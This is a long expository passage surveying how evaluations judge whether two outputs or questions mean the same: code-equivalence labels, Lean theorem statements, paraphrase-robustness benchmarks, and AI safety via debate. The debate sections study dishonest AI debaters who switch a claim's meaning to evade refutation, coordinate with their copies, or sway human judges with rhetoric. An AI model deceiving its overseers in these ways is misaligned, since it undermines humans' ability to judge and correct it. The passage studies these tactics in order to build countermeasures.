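In 4 of the 17 cases with wrong labels, the model had found a real difference that the contest's tests had missed. In the other 13, the problem allowed several correct outputs, so two passing programs could print different ones. Such programs weren't equivalent under the prompt's definition, which required their outputs to always be the same, but the labels recorded only whether both had passed the tests. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a program that is too slow for the contest fails even if it would eventually print the right output every time.

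The researchers examined only pairs on which the model disagreed with the label, so the 17 cases don't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Claude-Opus-4.7 and Gemini-3-Flash both agreed with GPT-o4-mini against the label on 24 of the 81 pairs. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that these pairs are intrinsically difficult, but some of them may be among the 17 cases, and all three models may have been right about those.

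### Formal theorem statements

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof of a theorem as stated in code, but not whether the code expresses the theorem that mathematicians have in mind. *Formal Papers*, Google DeepMind's collection of research mathematics translated into Lean by AI, warns that people still have to check that its formal statements are faithful to the originals.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

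$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no one could prove it. A misstatement that weakens a theorem is harder to notice, because it may be provable. For example, if a typo added the condition $n < 3$, no number would meet both conditions, and the statement would be trivially true.

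Xena also discusses the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code doesn't confirm the full result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the checker could assume that it did.

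Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a short statement with its informal version, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised, the relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of code. According to Xena, the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is better evidence against some errors than others. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail, but if it added something that didn't belong, the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

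Back-translation can help with the comparison. A language model puts the formal statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This again requires judging whether two pieces of prose mean the same thing, and the translation may hide an error. The faulty code in Xena's example is named "FermatsLastTheorem", so a model might reproduce the familiar theorem and overlook the zeros.

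Another method compares two formal statements by trying to prove each from the other. Suppose someone has already checked a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is limited to positive numbers. The faulty version implies the checked one, because it covers the same numbers as well as zero. But the checked version is true and the faulty one is false, so the proof can't go the other way, and the method counts the two statements as different.

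Testing whether each statement can be proved from the other is less useful when both are known theorems. A prover can then ignore the premise and prove the conclusion from scratch, so Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2 would count as equivalent, much as they do in philosophical accounts that give all necessary truths the same meaning. Allowing the prover only short, routine steps makes such false merges less likely, but it can also cause false splits when proving two versions equivalent takes a long argument.

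## Testing whether a model answers reworded questions the same way

A rewording test requires judging whether the reworded question still means the same as the original and whether the model's answers agree. An error in either judgement can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

A rewording can lose a detail, as when "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" becomes "When did BSkyB launch?" A model that answers 1998 to the first question and 1990 to the second is right both times, but the test records a change. Even when the rewording keeps the meaning, a strict comparison can record a change just because one answer leaves out the exact day. A comparison that is too loose misses real changes.

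### The accuracy gap and the flip rate

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the reworded ones. It can be small even if many answers change, because answers that become wrong and answers that become right cancel out. The flip rate counts only changes from right to wrong. For $n$ questions $q_i$ with reworded versions $q'_i$ and reference answers $a_i$, it is

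$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(f(q_i) = a_i\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big(f(q'_i) \ne a_i\big)$$

where $f(q)$ is the model's answer to $q$. Some researchers divide by the number of questions the model first answered correctly instead. *RoParQ* (2025) uses the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the wordings of each question, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After rewording, it gets 80 of those wrong but gets 70 of the other 200 right. The accuracy gap is only 1 point, but the flip rate, which counts changes from right to wrong, is 8% of all questions, or 10% of those the model first answered correctly.

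Bad paraphrases inflate the flip rate. Let $F$ be the flip rate on sound paraphrases, as a share of the questions first answered correctly. If a share $s$ of the paraphrases changes the question, and the answers to a share $b$ of these no longer match the old reference, the test reports

$$F_{\text{obs}} = (1-s)F + s\,b$$

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in *Hallucination-R1* to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. In a check of 100 questions, people judged that 83% of its paraphrases kept the meaning, which gives a realistic value of 0.17 for $s$. With $F$ at 10% and $b$ at 80%, the measured flip rate is 21.9%, more than double the true rate, and bad paraphrases cause 62% of the apparent flips. If the grader also rejects 3% of the right answers to sound paraphrases, the measured rate rises to 24.1%.

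A model that samples its answers may also give different answers to exactly the same question. Most of the studies below avoid this by having the model always choose the most likely next token.

### Three studies that found fragile answers

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. On average, the models chose the same option for all six wordings on roughly 70% to 85% of the questions. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models barely changed.

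Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checks of their paraphrases to future work, and their evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning is indirect. They point out that the models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. But this would also happen with bad paraphrases, because adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers. Average accuracy was the same on the first and the fifth paraphrase, which shows only that the two were about equally good or bad.

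The researchers' paraphrasing instructions may have caused some errors. They told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", but each question in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, is an unfinished passage with four endings to choose from. A paraphrase that completes the passage could give it a different ending.

Six of the most consistent models may always have chosen the same option, which would explain why they had nearly identical scores on each benchmark and averaged about 24%.

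In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two seven-billion-parameter models on about 600 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four comparisons. A program rejected paraphrases that were empty, identical to the original or much shorter, but it did not check their meaning. Navarro Carranza read the paraphrases and found that some added or left out information. Each comparison used about 300 questions, so a drop of 6 points is a net loss of about 18 correct answers, and a few dozen bad paraphrases could explain much of that drop.

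Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made much smaller changes to 677 GSM8K problems. They either replaced the characters' names or changed how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and discarded pairs in which the change made the problem ambiguous. A problem about Mary doesn't strictly mean the same as one about Anna, but this test only requires that both have the same correct answer. The table shows flip rates as a percentage of all pairs.

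| Model | All pairs | Names replaced | Numbers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 | 27.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 23.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 18.2 | 39.6 |

These rates are surprisingly high for such small changes. Since every flip is a wrong answer to a reworded problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved at most 60.4% of the problems with rewritten numbers. Yet Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that the model solved 84.8% of GSM8K problems on average across much more varied rewordings.

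Scoring could explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues told the models to put the final answer after a marker. If a problem that says "5 dollars" leads a model to answer "18 dollars" instead of "18", a program that compares strings would count a correct answer as a flip. Reading a sample of the flipped answers would show whether this happened.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

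Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. The templates left the question unchanged but varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format.

The researchers scored the replies both by answer matching with an LLM judge and by the method commonly used for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the common method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. For questions about stories, it counted the words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the reference was "50 years".

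On the harder ARC questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, when the program compared the probabilities of the option labels. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the LLM judge. One likely reason for the difference is that some templates lead a model to begin its reply with something other than an option's label. For example, one template asks for "I have chosen option [choice]", so the most likely first word is "I", and the program compares the small probabilities of the labels.

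The table shows results for four of the benchmarks. The rank correlation measures how similar the models' rankings are under two templates, averaged over all pairs of templates, and is 1 if the order never changes. For the last column, people graded one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
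|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder questions | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the usual scoring was as stable as the judge because its scoring program simplifies formulas before comparing them. The problem is therefore rigid matching, which a well-designed program can avoid.

Hua and colleagues also take the last column as evidence that templates matter little. Over all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions had the same result under every template. The other 27% switched between right and wrong depending on the template, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so average accuracy hardly changed. A constant result can also mean that the model was always wrong. The highest figure, 88%, comes from GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, where it got only about 16% of the questions right in tests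 by Faghih and colleagues. The results support the claim that benchmark averages depend little on the template, but they don't support the same claim about individual answers.

Lunardi and colleagues changed the question and kept the instructions fixed, while Hua and colleagues did the reverse. Their studies therefore don't settle whether models are sensitive to the wording of the question.

### Later tests with stricter checks

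Later work by Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) partly agrees with Hua and colleagues. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, they compared minimal prompts with clear prompts that state the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice tasks, results varied by 20% to 30% across minimal prompts but only 2% to 3% across clear ones. They found that with minimal prompts, models often assign the labels extremely small probabilities, so the choice between them is close to random. Clear prompts didn't remove all the sensitivity, and on some classification tasks they gave worse results than minimal prompts.

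*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an LLM judge's prompt could change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it graded. The verdicts varied more than those of human annotators, though combining several prompts made the judge's verdicts more stable. Hua and colleagues got similar results with a second judge on one benchmark, but that doesn't test whether rewording the judging prompt would change the results.

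Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly than the earlier studies did. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from four benchmarks and then to check whether each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original. They kept a paraphrase only if an entailment model also found that it and the original entailed each other, and they filtered out paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. People agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark. The 13 models they tested gave free-form answers.

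Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points. The researchers also measured a mismatch rate, which is how often the result for the original question differs from the most common result across all its wordings. It reached 23% for some models. The factual benchmarks grade not answering separately from answering wrongly, so a mismatch can occur without a correct answer. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 22% on SimpleQA but got only about 1% of the questions right, so most of its mismatches must be between wrong answers and no answer.

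To find out how much bad paraphrases contributed to mismatches, Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The table shows the mismatch rates in per cent.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | GPT-5 must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68 | 13.10 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.70 | 18.78 |

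The stricter check removed between a quarter and half of the mismatches for the three GPT models. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is, but that holds only for the weaker models. Bad paraphrases can cause a larger share of the apparent errors when the model is better.

Measures that look for any change across many wordings are especially vulnerable. If a share $s$ of paraphrases is bad, a set of $k$ contains at least one bad paraphrase with probability

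$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

People agreed with the original checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% were bad paraphrases, 47% of sets of eight paraphrases would contain at least one bad one. GPT-4.1 got different results for different wordings of 15% of the GSM8K questions, and bad paraphrases could account for much of this.

The same concern applies to paraphrases designed to cause errors. Yu and colleagues trained a model to write them. When GPT-5 was given one such paraphrase of each question it had first answered correctly, it got between 6.2% and 9.9% of them wrong, depending on the benchmark. A failure counted only if an LLM judge accepted the paraphrase as having the same meaning. But training rewarded paraphrases that passed such a judge and made a model fail, which could favour changes of meaning that the judge misses. On TruthfulQA, the judge accepted 87% of the paraphrases and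 people accepted 83%. If people were right about the 4-point difference, and four in five of those extra paraphrases led to an answer that was marked wrong, they would explain more than half of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate on that benchmark.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't make a set of paraphrases a good test either. People or judges will accept nearly all paraphrases that copy most of the original, but these reveal little about a model's sensitivity to wording. In the same study, the judge accepted 99% of the paraphrases by Qwen3-8B, most of which varied little in wording.

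*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change to a question if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. This standard suits questions with reference answers, and 99.8% of the cases the researchers checked met it. The most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score over six benchmarks by 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. Typos and similar noise lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. The researchers suggest that paraphrases by a language model may do little harm because they standardise the wording and make questions easier.

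They also split the variance of a model's results into two parts, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

One part of the variance reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the other reflects changes within a question. Across all kinds of changes, including typos, the second part made up about half of the variance for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial models. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of this may be random variation.

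The share can also be high when few answers change, so it is a poor measure of how often users would see a different result. For example, if a model always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and answers the last one correctly in half of that question's versions, the second part is still about 50% of the variance.

### Questions about values and opinions

Many questions about values have no reference answer, so a test compares the model's answers to different wordings of the same question. If a model's position on euthanasia changes with the wording, a single answer is weak evidence of what the model will say in other conversations. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, though less so on controversial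 topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

People's choices also depend on wording. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Researchers call such changes framing effects and often treat them as errors because the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

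Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie challenged this interpretation in 2006, in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They argued that a speaker's choice of description can carry information even when the descriptions are logically equivalent. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener can learn something about its history from the choice of words. In general, two equivalent frames $A$ and $B$ carry different information about a background fact $C$ if

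$$P(C \mid \text{speaker uses } A) \ne P(C \mid \text{speaker uses } B)$$

Suppose doctors give a treatment's survival rate 80% of the time when it is better than usual and 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise give its death rate. If both kinds of treatment are equally common, a patient who hears "90% survive" can infer a two-thirds probability that the treatment is better than usual, while a patient who hears "10% die" can infer a probability of one quarter. The two patients could reasonably make different choices. Such inferences don't explain every framing effect. In the disease problem, some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

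Language models learn from text in which people chose their words for reasons like these. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that prompts both specify a task and influence what task the model infers. A different answer to a reworded question about values is therefore not necessarily an error, even if the two versions are logically equivalent. Mutual entailment can't distinguish "90% survive" from "10% die", because each entails the other. Faghih and colleagues used a judge with a stricter prompt, which also tells it to check whether two questions imply the same thing and carry the same assumptions. Their paraphrases include supportive and confident versions of a question. The tone matters little when the answer is a date or a sum, but a supportive question about euthanasia may reveal the asker's opinion.

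Whether a model should answer a reworded question differently depends on what the new wording reveals. If the wording suggests that a treatment is better than usual, the model has good reason to change its advice about it. Wording that suggests the asker supports euthanasia may affect how the model should explain its verdict on whether euthanasia is right, but it is not a reason to change the verdict. A test can separate these cases by stating the relevant facts in both versions of the question, such as how the treatment compares with the usual one, so that the wording adds no information about them.

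Comparing models with people can also help explain why a model's answer changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave moral dilemmas to both. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when a rewording changed which action "no" stood for. People showed no such tendency. If the rewording had justified different advice, people would probably have responded to it too, so it is more likely that the models were biased towards the word "no".

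## Holding debaters to one meaning

A rewording test compares answers from separate conversations, but a claim in a debate can change meaning within a single conversation. The debater who made the claim may gain from the change.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say experiments have to test in each setting.

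In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument and leaves out beaches and weather. If both debaters choose their best arguments, the judge can decide the whole question by assessing the last point in dispute.

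Each step of the debate must connect with the one before. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is also wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After 20 halvings only a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The method works only if "the upper half" covers the same numbers when Alice adds up her counts as when she defends one of them. Irving and colleagues ensure this by including the lower end of each range and excluding the upper end, so no number belongs to both halves.

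### Arguments that rely on two readings

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics question, an opponent defended a wrong one, and the judge had ten minutes to decide. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often evade questions and steer attention elsewhere, so the researchers made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. But a claim of about 250 characters in ordinary language, taken out of its context, often had several reasonable readings.

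Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X can be read as X1, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes that X is true, the debater says that X meant X1. If the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater says that X meant X2. Each defence succeeds on its own, but neither reading makes both claims true.

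The researchers illustrated this with a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first count is correct, and the second is correct only if "between" includes 5 itself.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in the range | "There are two" | Can the counts be added? |
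|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | true | no, because 5 counts twice |
| No | 7 | false | yes |

In one example from the physics debates, a block of ice with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower, so the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the edge. "The iceberg's displacement" can mean the space the ice alone takes up below the waterline, or the space the ice and the air take up together.

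Suppose the ice weighs 920 grams and the bubble is a 200 cm³ cavity below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, here 920 cm³. At first, ice accounts for 720 cm³ of that and air for 200 cm³. Once water has replaced the air, ice accounts for all 920 cm³. The ice alone therefore displaces more water than before. An increase in the total displacement would make the water rise, but the total is still 920 cm³, so the change doesn't make the tub overflow.

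If a claim has only two readings, the opponent can ask which one the debater meant. But the claim about ice has more, because "displacement" might also refer to the air that the ice displaces, and "weight" has two meanings that differ slightly because air buoys the ice up. Explaining these meanings could take more text than the judge has time to read, and the explanation may itself be ambiguous. The judge can't just penalise ambiguity either, since an honest debater with the same character limit will also say ambiguous things.

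### Asking separate copies what they meant

The researchers' solution, cross-examination, uses the fact that an AI system can be copied. Applied to the primes, it works as follows:

1. The system saves a copy of the debater from the point at which the debater makes the claim.
2. The opponent puts a question to several such copies, for instance whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copies can't communicate, and they don't know how the debate has continued.
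3. If the copies agree, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that fails on their reading. If they say that 5 is excluded, for example, the opponent disputes the count of two.
4. If the copies contradict each other, the opponent quotes their answers to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the debate, so it uses the judge's time only if a debater quotes from it. Improvising is risky for a dishonest debater, because if each copy picks one of two readings at random, the chance that five copies all agree is one in 16. Refusing to answer may not help either, because the opponent can quote the refusal if the debater later relies on the claim.

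This procedure treats the meaning of a claim as whatever the speaker would have said it was at the time. One of the researchers pointed out that the speaker may not always know. Someone who asks "Should I eat whatever you think I should eat tonight?" can't say whether this is the same question as "Should I eat potatoes tonight?" They can say that the two are equivalent if the other person recommends potatoes.

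Complexity theory gives a measure of how much cross-examination adds. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. A debate of three statements about a question $q$ then tests whether

$$\exists a\;\, \forall b\;\, \exists c : \quad H(q, a, b, c) = 1$$

This means one debater has an opening statement $a$ such that, whatever the reply $b$, some further statement $c$ makes $H$ decide in that debater's favour. Longer debates continue the pattern and can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question.

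With cross-examination, debate can solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes all of PSPACE and probably much more. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Such a solution may be exponentially long, which is too long to write out in a debate, but the opponent can ask separate copies of the debater about any single entry in it. A debater will eventually contradict itself unless it settles on one solution, which it must then defend at its weakest point.

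The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, that the copies can't communicate, and that each debater can predict how the other's copies will answer. Using the same model for both sides makes such predictions easier, but each side might still concentrate on its own case and know little about the other's. Real debaters also have limited computing power. If an argument is too long for either side to understand fully, the honest debater may be sure that it contains a mistake and still not know which part to attack. The researchers also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater gains by coordinating with some of its copies while remaining unpredictable to others. Without an equilibrium, training could be unstable.

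### Telling whether the copies disagree

Cross-examination exposes a change of meaning only if someone can tell that two answers differ. Suppose one copy says that the range covers "numbers above 5, up to 10" and another says "6 to 10". The answers differ for 5.5 but not for any whole number, so they are equivalent in a debate about primes. A participant in the online discussion of the proposal gave the example of one copy answering "dog" and another "canine". These answers should count as different only when the difference matters, as it would if the next step of the argument excluded wolves. Comparing strings would wrongly treat them as different even when the difference is irrelevant.

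The researchers also designed a version for people, who can't be copied, that offers one way to make this comparison. Each team has two members, one of whom leaves the room before the debate. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed a definition, the opponent's absent teammate reads the opponent's notes up to the relevant point and gives their own definition. The challenger's absent teammate then sees both definitions and guesses which one came from the opponent's teammate. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate.

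If the two definitions mean the same, the guess should be right about half the time. The method's most obvious flaw, which participants in the discussion noted, is that anyone who expects to lose has an incentive to make a baseless challenge, since they would win half the time by luck. With AI systems, a rule could require at least nine correct guesses out of ten, using fresh copies each time. Random guessing would meet that standard only about 1% of the time.

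Even when repeated, the guesses still measure whether the later course of the debate has affected the answer in a recognisable way. If a debater tends to switch from "dog" to "canine" under pressure, the teammate may learn to tell the answers apart even though they mean the same thing. If both people choose a reading at random, their definitions will often conflict, but the teammate can't tell which one came from outside the room.

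Another proposal limits cross-examination to yes-or-no questions. The challenger writes a question, the debater and the absent teammate both answer it, and the challenger wins if their answers differ. This works well for a question such as "Does the range include 5?", because "yes" and "no" need no interpretation. But the debater and the teammate could agree in advance to say "yes" to everything. To prevent this, one participant suggested randomly giving one of them the opposite question, such as "Is the animal not a dog?" instead of "Is the animal a dog?" Someone then has to judge whether the two questions are exact opposites, which is also a judgement about meaning.

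Yes-or-no questions can also penalise honest debaters. If the challenger asks something obscure enough, like whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one hears it, two honest people may well give different answers. Such questions can miss evasion too. In a guessing game, for example, a player might claim to have chosen a secret word but keep switching to other words that fit the clues so far. Asking two copies of the player for the word would reveal that there isn't one, but if they were only asked whether they had a word in mind, both might falsely answer "yes".

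None of these methods helps if the question itself is vague. Two debaters can each use "alive" consistently and still disagree about whether viruses are alive, because they have different criteria for life.

### Agents that discuss until they agree

In some systems, AI models discuss a question to find an answer, and no judge picks a winner. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies of debate between models and found no settled definition of the method. An early definition says the models should reach a common answer, while another doesn't require them to agree. Most of the systems decide by vote, which requires working out which answers mean the same thing, just as a vote without discussion does. In systems that stop as soon as the models agree, that comparison also determines how long the discussion lasts.

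Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe such a system. Three to seven models first answer a question independently. In later rounds, each model sees the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and can revise its own answer. The discussion ends when the models agree and lasts at most five rounds. If they still disagree, a moderator, also a language model, chooses the answer.

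An LLM judge decides whether the models have reached consensus. Its prompt requires it to accept aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasing. It must reject consensus if the answers disagree about a date, a number or which thing they refer to, or if one of them "only partially overlaps" with another. Since all the answers must be equivalent, it isn't enough for each one to resemble the next. A judge that followed the prompt literally would treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different and start another round, even if the question was only about the year. If the judge accepted them as equivalent, it would return the "shortest clean" answer, "1998", and drop the exact date.

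A false merge ends the discussion before the models can resolve a real difference, while a false split adds another round in which a model with the right answer could be persuaded to change it. Discussions that ended after one round produced the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Models tend to agree immediately on easy questions, so this gap doesn't show that stopping earlier would help.

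Pitre and colleagues used language models to label the errors in 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A discussion could have several labels.

| Error | Discussions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The group treated different answers as equivalent | 55 | 1.7% |
| Apparent agreement hid an unresolved conflict | 153 | 4.8% |
| The group agreed too early, without checking the answer | 1,913 | 59.6% |

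False merges seem rare, partly because many tasks required agents to choose an option, give a binary verdict or write a program, which left little room for such errors. Even if all 55 cases came from the 1,425 failed discussions of questions with short free-form answers, they would make up only about 4% of those discussions. But the labelling model may have missed some false merges for the same reason the consensus judge did, and the counts leave out discussions in which a false merge happened to produce the right answer.

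Most of the early agreement was probably real agreement on a wrong answer, which better matching can't prevent. In a hidden conflict, by contrast, two models give the same final answer but interpret the question differently, and a judge that compares only the answers will miss the difference.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that seeking consensus also discards useful disagreements. Let $X_0$ be what a judge knows at the start, $M$ all the messages in the discussion and $\Phi_\cap(M)$ the content that remains once the models have agreed. If $R$ is the lowest error rate that any judge could achieve with the given information, then

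$$R\big(X_0, \Phi_\cap(M)\big) \ge R(X_0, M)$$

An ideal judge who sees everything can ignore the disagreements, so seeing them can't increase the error rate. Removing them does harm if they would sometimes have reversed the verdict. Suppose one model notices that a maths problem breaks a rule, then drops the objection to reach agreement. A judge who sees only the agreed text won't learn about the violation. Extracting the agreed content also requires deciding which statements mean the same thing. A filter that compares wording would drop points the models agreed on but worded differently.

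Chen and colleagues also conclude that an ideal judge does at least as well with consensus-seeking debate as with competitive debate. But they define the performance of competitive debate by its worst equilibrium, in which the messages contain no information about the answer, and that of consensus-seeking debate by its best equilibrium. This result therefore doesn't show which approach works better under equal conditions.

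Their experiments compare the approaches directly by having pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers, with one model in each pair also acting as judge. In the collaborative method, which Chen and colleagues designed, each model should supply missing evidence and accept the other's correct points, but the two don't have to agree. The table shows average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found, and gives more weight to the second.

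| Models | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Seeking consensus helped slightly when the models were about equally good, but lowered the score when one was much weaker. The gap between the consensus-seeking and collaborative methods is only 1.4 to 2.6 points, and lost disagreements may not explain all of it, because the collaborative method also checks quotations against the source text and has the models look for flaws in their own claims.

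### How rhetoric affects human judges

An ideal judge can ignore irrelevant parts of a debate, but a human judge may be swayed by them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), with 369 participants and 68 debates based on four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each participant read one debate, but not the original story, and chose the side they believed.

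The researchers left four of the debates unaltered. In the other 64, they regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttal using one of four rhetorical techniques. They used each technique for the culprit's accuser in half of its debates and for the other side in the rest. On average, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The techniques differed in how much they changed beyond the wording.

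| Technique | What changed | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Technical wording, with the same facts and reasoning | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | A flawed inference from the same facts | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Anchoring | One interpretation comes first and returns in the rebuttal | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | A second reason, with its own supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

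Only the jargon debates come close to testing whether different words with the same meaning can change a verdict, and their result is compatible with no effect. The combined result is clearer, but it includes debates where the content changed. Participants who read a longer argument were also given another reason to believe it, which may have justified some of the changed verdicts. Even the jargon may have altered the meaning. Debates had to pass checks on the quality of their arguments and their effect on six language models, but neither check tested whether the altered text meant the same as the original.

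The second check probably also made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one of the six models switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. The 8.6 points were therefore measured only on alterations that had already switched at least one model.

One of the fallacies, the straw man, is a false claim of equivalence. A debater restates the opponent's position in a more extreme form and attacks that version. For example, doubt about a single timestamp becomes the view that no digital record can be trusted. The judge then has to notice that the restatement changes the meaning. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a rhetorical technique. These participants chose that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%).

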